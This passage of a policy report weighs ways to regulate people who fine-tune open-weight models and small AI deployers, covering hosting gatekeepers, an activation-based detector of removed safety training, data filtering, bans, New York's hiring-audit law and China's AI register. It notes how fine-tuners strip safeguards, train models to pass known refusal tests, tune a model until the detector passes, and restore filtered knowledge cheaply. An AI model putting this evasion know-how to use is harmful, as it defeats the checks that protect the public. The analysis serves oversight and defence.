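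Over-blocking would be a particular danger with repackaged models. One of the three largest accounts in the 10a Labs study had published more than 26,000 models, a small part of which lacked safeguards. A host that closed the account to be safe would remove thousands of ordinary files. The supervisor could reduce such mistakes by punishing gatekeepers for skipping the required checks instead of for every bad customer who gets through, and by letting rejected customers appeal.

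The checks could also give large companies more power over small ones. An upstream developer that vets fine-tuners learns what they are planning, and may sell a competing product. Google and Microsoft likewise rent out chips and develop models of their own. Williams and colleagues worry that developers held responsible for modifications might forbid them, which would protect those developers from both the supervisor and competitors. Requiring companies to publish their reasons for refusals and to apply the same test to their own products would help a little.

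### Foreign hosts and home computers

Gatekeepers are useful only if people can't easily go around them. A fine-tuner who dislikes Hugging Face's checks can publish on a Chinese platform or share the file directly with other users. The EU or the United States could order local internet providers to block a foreign site, but that is a drastic response to a few thousand small models. Strict rules in one country could make matters worse by moving uploads from a host that answers officials' questions to one that doesn't.

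People can also run models on their own computers, where no gatekeeper can control them. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up about 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

The largest open-weight models, by contrast, are too big for most home computers. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes even after the same compression, while a good home graphics card holds 24 to 32. Some enthusiasts will build a big enough machine, but most people who want to run such a model, and nearly all who want to fine-tune it, will rent chips or pay a company to run it for them. Gatekeepers therefore have the most control over the models that could do the most damage, although each improvement in small models and home hardware weakens that control.

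## Which approaches fit people who fine-tune open-weight models

Older regulators have six main ways of dealing with small firms: exemptions, tiers, modification rules, audits, industry bodies and gatekeepers. These have worked best where some or all of five conditions held:

1. The supervisor can find the firm. FINRA has a record of every broker it oversees, whereas the FDA can't schedule an inspection of a drug plant that never registered.
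2. The firm is within reach of the law. The FDA gets into factories in India because they want to sell drugs to Americans.
3. The firm has money or a licence to lose. A broker whom FINRA bars from the industry loses a living.
4. The firm's size or activity limits the harm. An ultralight can't do much damage, and nor can a compounding pharmacy that makes drugs only for named patients.
5. Somebody can withdraw a bad product. Regulators grounded the jets with Tamarack's winglets until their owners installed a fix.

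The fifth condition never holds once someone has published a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. A supervisor that reviews fine-tuners after release, as examiners review banks, will often be too late. A useful check has to come before publication, or at least reduce later downloads. Whether the other four conditions hold depends on the fine-tuner.

### A start-up, a university group and a hobbyist

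Suppose a start-up with twelve employees and $5 million from investors fine-tunes a large open-weight model to find flaws in software. It publishes the weights to attract attention and sells a hosted version to companies. A supervisor can find the start-up easily because it advertises. It also has an office, a bank account and investors who would not want it fined. But even a company this small can publish a model that helps thousands of people break into computers. If something goes wrong, the company can switch off the hosted version, but it can't recall the published weights.

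A university group is also easy to find. Suppose a professor and four students remove the safeguards from open-weight models to study how to make removal harder. They publish under their own names, and their university has to obey the law. They have no licence and little money, but they rely on grants, shared computers and the approval of an ethics committee, and could lose any of these. They could do as much harm as the start-up by posting the modified weights, but they have less reason to, because they can publish the results and give the weights only to other researchers who ask.

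The third fine-tuner is an anonymous hobbyist who strips the safeguards from a model over a weekend, uploads it from a new account and never publishes another. The supervisor has at most an email address, possibly for someone in another country, and has no licence to revoke. This case is common, since 61% of the producers that 10a Labs counted had published only one model without safeguards.

### How the six approaches score

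In the table, "good" means the approach would probably improve the fine-tuner's conduct at a reasonable cost. The scores are judgments based on how each approach has worked in older industries. The row on modification rules assumes registration and a standard safety test, because hardly any fine-tuner reaches the EU's one-third compute threshold.

| Approach | Funded start-up | University group | Anonymous hobbyist |
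|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Fair: safe only if the original model is weak | Fair: spares research, but sets no limit on what the group posts | Fair: costs nothing, and most duties would not reach this person anyway |
| Tiers based on tested ability | Good: it can look up the original model's tier and plan for the duties | Good: research on weaker models stays free | Poor: nobody can make this person follow the tier's duties |
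| Modification rules | Good: it can register and run the test | Fair: it needs permission to remove safeguards for research | Poor: people with something to hide won't register |
| Audits | Fair: it can afford a $2,600 check, but may release new versions between audits | Poor: few grants would cover one, and an ethics committee can do part of the work | Poor: nobody would pay |
| Industry bodies | Fair: expulsion could cost it customers | Poor: it sells nothing, so expulsion costs it little | Poor: this person would not join |
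| Gatekeepers | Good: it needs a host and a cloud provider | Fair: a host can check its uploads, but the university may own the chips | Fair: a host can check and remove the file, but copies survive |

The start-up is much like the small firms that older regulators already supervise, so most of their methods would work on it. Only gatekeepers, such as model-hosting sites, offer any real control over the hobbyist, because a host can act on a model file without knowing who made it. Larger fines would not help much. If investigators could identify one anonymous uploader in fifty, a $10,000 fine would cost the average offender $200.

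A supervisor may concentrate on the start-ups and universities because it can reach them. The duties it places on people who identify themselves must be easy to meet, though, or they will mostly encourage anonymity. A student who has to register and run tests under a real name, for example, can avoid both by opening an account under a false name.

### Testing the model's internal activity

A supervisor can examine a fine-tuned model even when it can't examine the fine-tuner. Counting how many harmful requests the model refuses is not enough, because a fine-tuner can train it to refuse well-known test questions and answer others. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, Google Cloud, August 2026) describes a tool that examines the model's internal activations instead.

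When a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. In a model with ordinary safety training, harmful and harmless prompts usually produce clearly different activations. Removing that training often makes the activations for the two kinds of prompt more alike.

The tool gives the model 16 pairs of prompts on each of three themes: harmful content, attempts to override the model's instructions, and requests it should refuse. One pair sets a question about building an explosive device against one about building a birdhouse. The tool finds the direction that runs from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, places every prompt along it and calculates

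separation = (harmful average − harmless average) / typical spread within each group

A model passes if its separation is above 3.5 and gets a warning if it is between 2 and 3.5. If the separation is below 2, the tool reports that it found no safety training. An optional second check compares the direction with a stored record from the original model to see whether it has shifted.

Messenger tested the tool on 14 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Seven were presented as having ordinary safety training, two had never had any, and five came from fine-tuners who had removed the safeguards or left them out. To test the pass marks fairly, Messenger set them using 13 of the models, classified the one left out, and repeated this for each model. The tool classified 10 of the 14 models correctly (71%).

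Two of the four errors arguably come from wrong labels. The tool rated one model unsafe although it was labeled ordinary, and that model complied with 95% of harmful requests. The tool also rated a modified model worse than its label called for, and that model complied with 93%.

The remaining two errors are more serious, because the modified models passed the basic check while complying with nearly every harmful request. Messenger reports that the second check caught one of them. That seems doubtful, since the model's average similarity to the original was 0.83, above the pass mark of 0.8. Neither check caught the other model, whose changes left no trace in the layers the tool reads.

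The basic check caught three of the five modified models. The sample is so small that the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. For 26 of the 42 scores (three per model), the 95% confidence interval included the pass mark, so different prompts could have changed the result. If the tool judged harmful content by the lower end of each interval, four of the six ordinary models that now pass would fail. Messenger recommends the tool only as a quick first screen, followed by tests of how the model behaves.

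### Could a host check every upload?

A host could easily afford to check every upload. Hugging Face gained roughly 2,500 public models a day between January and August 2026. The tool takes 10 to 40 seconds per model on a data-centre chip. At 40 seconds each, the checks would take 28 chip-hours a day, which costs about $70 at $2.50 an hour. Messenger also gave each model 20 harmful requests, which took another two or three minutes. Including that step would add about $310 a day, bringing the total to roughly $140,000 a year. The real bill would be higher, because the largest models need several chips at once and the host has to load each file first. Image generators would need a different tool.

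Wrong results are a bigger problem than cost. Messenger cites a count of 8,608 repositories with altered safety training, which is well under 1% of the models on the site. Suppose 10 of each day's 2,500 uploads have altered safeguards, and the check catches eight of them but also flags 5% of the others. The host would get about 130 alerts a day, and only eight would be for models with altered safeguards. Some of the other alerts would correctly detect missing safeguards but in harmless cases, because developers often publish models that have never had safety training so that others can build on them.

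A host could still use the check to choose which uploads to test properly, and then add a warning label or ask the uploader for an explanation. It should not delete files based on the first check alone. Messenger has published the tool's code, so a fine-tuner can run the check before uploading and adjust the model until it passes. The check also tests only for missing safeguards, so it would miss a medical model that leaves out drug warnings.

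### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Who fine-tunes a model would matter less if the model were hard to make dangerous. Ordinary safety training mostly suppresses dangerous information without removing it from the model, so a little more training can bring it back. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent the model from learning that information at all.

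The researchers filtered the model's training text. A simple program searched each document for terms linked to biological threats and let more than 90% of documents through. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded the rest. In a milder version, a small AI model reviewed some of the suspicious documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training.

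O'Brien and colleagues then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without the filter, and tested them on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The models trained with the filter knew much less of this biology and did no better than chance on the harder form of the test. Their general abilities did not suffer.

To see how long this would last, the researchers fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one update of the model's parameters), whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid the safeguards that the researchers had added after training. Filtering therefore also protects against accidental damage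 by careless fine-tuners.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it in a document. An additional safeguard helped with this, but none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

### Later tests of filtering

Researchers have since tested filtering several times, with mixed results. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares it with "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge after training. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as much text after filtering out individual words and word fragments as it did after unlearning. Restoring it after filtering whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, took only 1.5 times as much.

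Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from proteins instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, but fine-tuning restored the lost performance for about $80, even in the largest model. The researchers estimate that someone with the right data and skills could undo the filter in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100.

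*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) re-tested O'Brien and colleagues' models and found that the advantage of filtering could disappear or even reverse. In November, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reported a more hopeful result from combining filtering with training that suppresses the unwanted knowledge. Restoring medical knowledge after this combined treatment took more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. The model had 1 billion parameters, and nobody knows yet whether the result holds for large models or dangerous subjects.

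A cost of $100 won't stop a determined person, but the cost rises with the size of the model. If it rises in proportion, the cost for a model 100 times as large would be up to $10,000. Finding the right data may be harder than paying for the chips. Filtering suits biological weapons better than hacking, because few people need detailed knowledge of biological weapons, while a model that writes good software has already learned much of what a hacker needs.

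Filtering has a practical advantage for a supervisor because only a few upstream developers have to do it, and officials can examine them. The supervisor should still check that the filter worked. It could require each developer to try hard to restore the missing knowledge before publishing the model, and to report how much effort that took.

### Banning a product

Lawmakers can also ban a particular product instead of supervising the people who might make it. A ban needs no register or yearly examinations, and it applies to a student as much as to a company. Europe and Britain have recently banned some AI products.

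The EU's ban on "nudification" took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It forbids marketing or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

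The ban on "nudification" extends beyond apps designed for the purpose, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Under the provisional deal described in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), it would also apply to systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such images. A start-up that sells a general image generator therefore has to think about safeguards too. It is less clear whether the ban covers someone who publishes only a fine-tuned model, because it refers to AI systems. In October, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues asked the EU in *Targeted and Ignored* (2026) to make sure the ban covered the misuse of open-weight models.

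Enforcement has started slowly. Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the biggest sites were still online on the first day. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026), the leading sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026) complained that Austria had not named an authority to enforce the ban.

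After one day, the only leading site that had disappeared was one under Estonian law. This suggests that a ban still depends on being able to find and reach the offender, though one day is too short to judge a law. The Commission has already asked gatekeepers Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to stop these tools from spreading.

### Britain's criminal offences

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* fits fine-tuners better. It criminalises making or adapting a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, and possessing or supplying one. A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", which plainly covers a file of model weights, and "adapt" covers fine-tuning. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, which is a threat even to people with no money or licence to lose. The offence had not come into force as of late July 2026.

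The same Act protects an internet host that stores such a model without knowing what it is, as long as the host removes it promptly after finding out. This gives hosts a reason to act on reports, but not to look for such models themselves, since they would have to remove any they found.

A separate offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers tools for making fake intimate images of adults, and has applied since 29 June. Making, adapting or supplying such a tool carries up to three years in prison, but the offence does not cover possession alone. Someone who took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool from making such images without consent has a defence. That defence is available to a careful developer of a general image model, but not to someone who fine-tunes a model specifically to undress people.

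Banning possession of a model creates a problem for safety testers, who may need a copy to find out what it can do. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a power to let approved organisations hold these models for testing. Other bans on models would need a similar exception, because without one a university group that tests models would be easier to prosecute than a hobbyist.

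Bans work best for products that have no good use and are easy to recognise. A generator of child abuse images meets both conditions, but few other models do. A model without safeguards can help a criminal write an attack or a researcher design a defence. A medical model that omits some drug warnings is faulty, but a ban can't usefully describe such faults in advance. Bans can therefore replace supervision for only a small part of what fine-tuners do.

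### The case for leaving fine-tuners alone

The best argument against regulating fine-tuners is that most of them do useful or harmless work, and the rules would mainly burden those people, while fine-tuners who want to do harm would skip the paperwork. About 200 new derivatives of Qwen appear each day. If each one required an hour of paperwork, that one family of models would keep about 40 people busy full-time.

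Research depends on open models too. Microsoft (2026) argues in a letter that open weights let many people examine a model, find its weaknesses and improve its safeguards, and that protections should respond to demonstrated harms. Microsoft rents out the chips on which people run such models, so it has an interest in the outcome. But the work on filtering supports its point, because O'Brien and colleagues published their models, which let Rosati and colleagues show that the protection was weaker than it looked.

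Fine-tuning also gives small companies a way to compete. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* points out that the owner of a closed model will build only a limited number of products around it, while anyone can build on an open one. Speakers of small languages benefit too. A large company may never support a language that 200,000 people speak, but a teacher who speaks it can fine-tune an existing model on local texts.

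Williams and colleagues found few verified cases of modified models causing concrete harm. Ordinary criminal law already covers people who use a model to commit fraud or break into a computer. Rules in one country would also do little about fine-tuners elsewhere. According to Just Security, export controls are unlikely to succeed when communities of fine-tuners exist on every continent.

### What stronger open models change

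These are good reasons to leave most fine-tuners alone today, but the argument that few harms have been proven is getting weaker. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of the members, including about one in six of the women, to deepfake pornography. Manipulated images of eight women were still online, while many of the others appeared only in search results or on pages linking to nudification tools.

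Past experience also comes mostly from weaker models. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues wrote that open-weight models were six to twelve months behind closed ones. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the average gap is now about three months. The two figures may not measure the same thing, and general ability is an imperfect guide to danger. But if a closed model can do something alarming today, people will probably soon be able to download and modify one that can do the same. Özcan's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls each new release without better safeguards "another uncontrolled experiment on the public".

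A supervisor may not need to examine every fine-tuner, because most of the new danger comes from the original model. The most important decision is therefore whether its developer should publish the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers for that decision, with more openness for models that pose less risk. Fine-tuners of weaker models could then stay exempt. For stronger models, named fine-tuners would register and run a standard test, and hosts would check everyone else's uploads.

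A foreign developer may publish a powerful model anyway. The three-month gap is then most useful for giving others time to prepare. US bank supervisors gave banks such time in May 2026, when the closed model Mythos prompted them to pause some examinations. If the average gap held for hacking ability, the banks had until about the end of the summer before anyone could download a model as capable as Mythos.

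## Which approaches fit small deployers of capable AI

Most deployers are registered businesses, such as clinics, with customers, bank accounts and an address, so they can't operate anonymously as a hobbyist publishing a fine-tuned model can. Many already answer to a regulator for the work in which they use AI. They can usually stop using a faulty product, or switch it off if they run it themselves. The main difficulty is that there are so many of them, and an outsider can't easily tell which ones use AI for anything important.

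### A clinic, a lender and a seller of agents

The table applies the five conditions under which older regulators have done best to three hypothetical small deployers. The first is a clinic run by three doctors, one of the forty clinics that subscribe to the writing assistant. The second is a small online lender that uses an AI model to score loan applicants. The third is a four-person firm selling an AI agent (software that uses a model to carry out tasks, not just answer questions) that pays suppliers' invoices for 300 online shops.

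| Condition | Clinic | Lender | Agent seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supervisor can find it | Yes: health authorities keep a register | Yes: it usually needs a licence | Partly: it advertises, but no register lists it |
| The law can reach it | Yes: it treats patients on its premises | Yes: it lends and collects money locally | Partly: it may be based abroad |
| It has money or a licence to lose | Yes: the doctors' licences | Yes: its licence and its capital | Hardly: it has customers but little money |
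| Its size or activity limits the harm | Partly: it has few patients, but a mistake could kill one | Partly: it has few borrowers, but other lenders may use the same model | No: one fault can reach every shop |
| Somebody can withdraw the product | Yes: the clinic or the seller can | Yes: the lender can go back to manual checks | Yes, if the firm hosts the agent, though some payments may be lost |

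The clinic and the lender meet most of the conditions, so a supervisor could use familiar methods on them. The agent seller is more worrying. If each shop's agent makes 50 payments a day, the firm's product makes 15,000, and an error rate of one in 1,000 would send 15 of them to the wrong place. No regulator licenses the firm for this work, and a supervisor couldn't tell from its staff of four how much money passes through its software.

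### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City has tried to supervise deployers by making them publish audits. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check them for bias every year, post the results online and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and races. If it advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40/50, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio and relies on publicity instead. The theory is that applicants will avoid employers with biased tools.

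In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers a few months after the law took effect. The students searched as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University students, so the results may differ for other kinds of work.

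It is tempting to conclude that 95% of these employers were breaking the law. But an employer might have posted nothing because it:

- used no such tool
- had never heard of the law
- had decided that the law didn't cover its tool
- was still looking for an auditor
- had an audit and chose to keep it private
- notified candidates by email or post instead of online
- had put the audit somewhere hard to find

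Some of these are breaches and some are not, and they all look the same from outside. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

The definition of a covered tool makes the problem worse. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's score, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

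The published audits also looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the level at which US officials traditionally start to suspect discrimination. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. A lawyer might well advise a client not to publish a bad audit, because the penalty for breaking Local Law 144 is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a bad ratio could help someone win a much larger discrimination case.

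Most employers lease their tools from software vendors, and the law doesn't cover those vendors. Wright and colleagues point out that the employer and its auditor typically can't see the vendor's training data or the tool's inner workings. A rule that made each of the forty clinics audit the writing assistant would have the same flaw, and the clinics would pay for the same audit forty times.

Few audits were published. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every public audit, and by early November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, in a city with well over 100,000 employers.

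### What the Comptroller found

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law, mostly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

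The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about auditors' independence and their data. If most of those were real, the department missed more than nine in ten problems at the companies it reviewed. It had a workbook for these reviews and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but it used neither.

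Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller thought the law allowed proactive enforcement. Officials can read a published audit without waiting for a complaint, but they learn nothing from it about the employers that published none.

The department blamed limited resources and said it had no evidence of widespread breaches. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. For example, it agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools, but declined to look for breaches nobody had complained about or to find out why complaints were so rare. These are serious omissions because few applicants know that software has scored them.

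The department may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes more money, more staff and a commissioner who brought an aggressive approach from the Federal Trade Commission. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

More staff would help with the published audits but wouldn't solve null compliance. The city could address that by making every employer above a certain size file a one-page statement that lists the hiring tools it uses and explains why it thinks the law doesn't cover any it considers exempt. Officials, who can't punish an employer for staying silent, could then punish it for filing a false statement.

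### China's register of AI services

China gives approved products a number, which makes silence easier to interpret. A company must file with the internet regulator before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. It follows one of two routes, depending on whether it has its own model.

A company with its own model needs a full filing. According to the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions, it must submit a safety self-assessment, a list of keywords to block, sets of test questions and its rules for labelling training data. The provincial office reviews these before the national office does. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets out safety requirements for such services. Under an earlier version from 2024, a service had to refuse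 at least 95% of a sample of prohibited questions and no more than 5% of harmless ones. Many products also need a separate filing for their algorithms, as Yin, Deng and colleagues explain in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

A company whose product just calls a model that someone else has filed can use a simpler procedure called registration. The company deals only with the local office and submits less paperwork, because officials have already reviewed the model. The product then receives a "launch number", according to AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*. Products under either procedure must display the model's name and the relevant number prominently or on their details page.

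By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed a filing and 955 products had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Registration, the lighter route, is now used more than filing, with 224 new registrations and 133 new filings in September and October.

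According to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a company that changes a model's weights probably has to make the full filing instead of taking the lighter route, while one that only writes new instructions for the model may not have to. This covers far more fine-tuners than the EU's one-third compute rule. If the six-person company offered its assistant to the Chinese public, it would probably need a full filing, however little computing power it had used.

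Scholars disagree about whether this process amounts to licensing. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts two accounts. Angela Zhang reports that lawyers see many firms merely registering their safety assessments, while Matt Sheehan found that officials withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. The difference matters little in practice to a small firm that can't launch until it has a number. The process typically takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*.

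### How much the register misses

The register holds 2,200 entries, while China gained 55,000 generative AI companies in the first half of 2026 (MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026*). Many of those companies may have no public product, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. But in April officials began a campaign against misuse of AI that also targeted failure to file, and by early July they had taken action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents (Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作*, 2026). That is over six times as many products as the register held in October, though Xinhua doesn't give the number that had failed to file.

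App stores do some of the checking. Huawei's store now checks for a filing when it reviews generative AI apps. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reports that the stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo screen developers and re-test samples of the apps they already carry. A displayed filing number makes the filing check easy, because a store can compare the number with the official list without understanding the model.

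The register is a weaker guide to safety than its size suggests. ChinaTalk notes that the register generally lists a family of models only once, so officials rarely see later versions. It also leaves out AI that companies use internally. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the safety standard, questions whether officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts when Chinese companies update their models so quickly.

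The system also exists largely to control what the public reads. An assistant that only doctors use would probably fall outside it, and a test bank built around forbidden speech wouldn't reveal a missing drug warning. Other countries could still copy the two routes and the displayed number without the censorship, but they would need to cover different products, such as those that affect medical treatment, credit or payments.

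### The EU's duties on deployers

The EU's AI Act regulates deployers according to what they use AI for. It defines "deployer" narrowly, as anyone who uses an AI system in their work. A firm that sells an AI product under its own name is a "provider", and providers have most of the demanding duties. The clinic and the lender are therefore deployers under the Act, while the six-person company and the agent seller are providers.

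The main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for listed purposes, such as hiring people or judging whether they can repay a loan, and AI in some products that already need safety certification, such as many medical devices. A deployer of such a system must:

- follow the provider's instructions
- put a competent person in charge of overseeing it
- make sure that any data it feeds in is suitable
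- watch how the system performs, stop using it if it seems dangerous, and report serious incidents
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
- tell people when the system helps make certain decisions about them

A lender that uses an AI system to score individuals must also assess in advance how the system could affect their rights. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or sells it under its own name, takes on the provider's duties.

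None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in certified products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The lender therefore has another year to prepare. The clinic has until August 2028 if its writing assistant counts as a medical device, which probably depends on whether it advises on treatment.

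Small firms get some relief, but most of it helps companies that sell AI rather than those that use it. Small providers can use simpler technical documentation, and small firms get priority access to "sandboxes", in which officials help companies test products before launch. The omnibus extends several of these concessions to "small mid-caps", companies above the usual size limit for a small business but with fewer than 750 employees. A three-doctor clinic has the same basic duties as a hospital. That seems right for the duty to stop using a dangerous system, which takes little effort. The duty to appoint a competent overseer is harder for the clinic to meet, because its only candidates are three busy doctors.

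Fines are smaller too. Breaching the deployer duties carries a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large firms and whichever is lower for small ones. A clinic with €1 million in turnover therefore risks at most €30,000. If officials examined 8% of clinics a year and spotted half of the breaches, a clinic in breach would face an expected fine of at most €1,200 a year. That is unlikely to change anyone's behaviour, and the body that licenses the clinic's doctors is a much stronger deterrent.

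The agent that pays invoices is probably not high-risk, because paying a shop's suppliers isn't one of the listed purposes. Its seller might only have to make sure people know when they are dealing with a machine. Of the three deployers, this one therefore has the lightest duties as well as the weakest outside supervision.

### A registry of cleared models

Thomas proposes testing a model once and then relying on deployers not to make it less safe. A US supervisor would test open-weight models at public expense and keep a registry of those that pass. If a model failed, whoever submitted it could add safeguards and pay for another test. Companies could deploy only registered models, and each would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not fine-tuned the model to weaken its safeguards or increase its dangerous abilities. He proposes this mainly for foreign models, whose developers have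 no reason to cooperate with American officials.

The testing is affordable. If a thorough test cost $59,000, as an FDA inspection does, testing all 817 models in Interconnects' index would cost about $48 million. A registry would also help small deployers, who could choose a model from it without judging the model's safety themselves. Somebody would have to keep the registry up to date, since a model that was safe last year may become dangerous when people find better ways to use it.

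But Thomas doesn't name anyone who would check the attestations. Cloud providers and the developers of open-weight models can rarely see what a fine-tuner has done, and customers see only the product.

Employees would know if their company had made a false attestation. Under US law, whistleblowers receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers from companies that defraud it, and a similar reward for reporting false attestations could work at large firms. But at a company with only $300,000 to recover, the reward would be at most $90,000, and the whistleblower would probably lose their job. In a team of six, the owner could also guess who had reported the company.

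Officials would have to do some of the checking, but much of it could be quick. The registry could store a digital fingerprint of each cleared model, and a company that used the model unchanged could show that its own file matched. Any fine-tuning, harmless or not, changes the fingerprint, so for modified models officials could open an account with the product and compare its refusals with those of the cleared original. At half a day per check, ten examiners could do about 4,600 a year and get through 13,000 deployers in under three years. They would need a legal right to obtain test accounts, since some products are sold only to hospitals or banks.

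A check of this kind could expose a false attestation, but the writing-assistant company's attestation would be true, because its model became less cautious by accident. The attestation would be more useful if the company also had to submit results from a standard test for its type of product. The test for medical products could include a few hundred fictional patients, some of whom take drugs that interact badly.

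### Sector regulators or one AI supervisor

A health regulator would be well placed to write that medical test. Industry regulators also keep registers of firms, and can inspect them and withdraw their licences. They could add AI checks to the visits they already make. If a health regulator inspects 7,000 services a year and spends two extra hours on AI at each, it needs about nine more full-time inspectors. A new agency would need far more people than that just to find the same services.

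The EU has partly adopted this approach. Under the AI Act, financial supervisors generally oversee the high-risk systems that banks and other regulated lenders use in their financial services, and medical device authorities oversee AI in those devices.

Many of these regulators are already struggling with their ordinary work. England's Care Quality Commission, which inspects clinics and hospitals, carried out about 7,000 inspections in 2023–24, down from about 16,000 four years earlier. A government review led by Penny Dash found in 2024 that the Commission had never rated roughly one in five of the services it could rate. Many regulators also lack the skills to assess AI tools, as the survey of financial supervisors found.

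The other weakness of sector regulators is the gaps between them. A clinic's inspector looks at the clinic, not at the company that wrote its software. A device regulator might look at the company, but US law exempts some software that merely advises doctors who can check its reasoning. No particular regulator would check the agent that pays invoices. And if a fault in one popular model affects both medical notes and loan decisions, a health regulator and a bank supervisor might each see a few odd cases and miss the connection.

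Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency, which could close some of these gaps. It would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, and protect competition and personal data. Their case is persuasive for technology companies that no existing regulator covers, but less so for the clinic, because its own regulator would still have to inspect it and its three doctors would have two sets of officials to satisfy. Thomas, writing about who should oversee his proposed industry body, warns that a new independent agency could take years to set up.

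A mixture of sector regulators and a central technical unit looks best. Sector regulators would examine the firms they already license. The central unit would write tests with those regulators, compare reports from different industries and supervise firms that no other regulator covers. The unit would have to do more than offer help on request, since New York's enforcement department could have asked the city's technology office for help but did not. A law could require sector regulators to use the unit's tests and to report every serious incident involving AI to it.

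### How the approaches score

The table scores the six approaches for each kind of deployer, along with two others that matter more for deployers than for fine-tuners. As with fine-tuners, the scores are judgments.

| Approach | Clinic | Lender | Agent seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Fair: safe for office tasks, but not for notes that affect treatment | Poor: a small lender can still turn people away unfairly | Poor: a tiny firm can serve hundreds of businesses |
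| Tiers based on use | Good: patients' treatment is easy to single out | Good: so are loan decisions | Fair: customers can give the agent new tasks |
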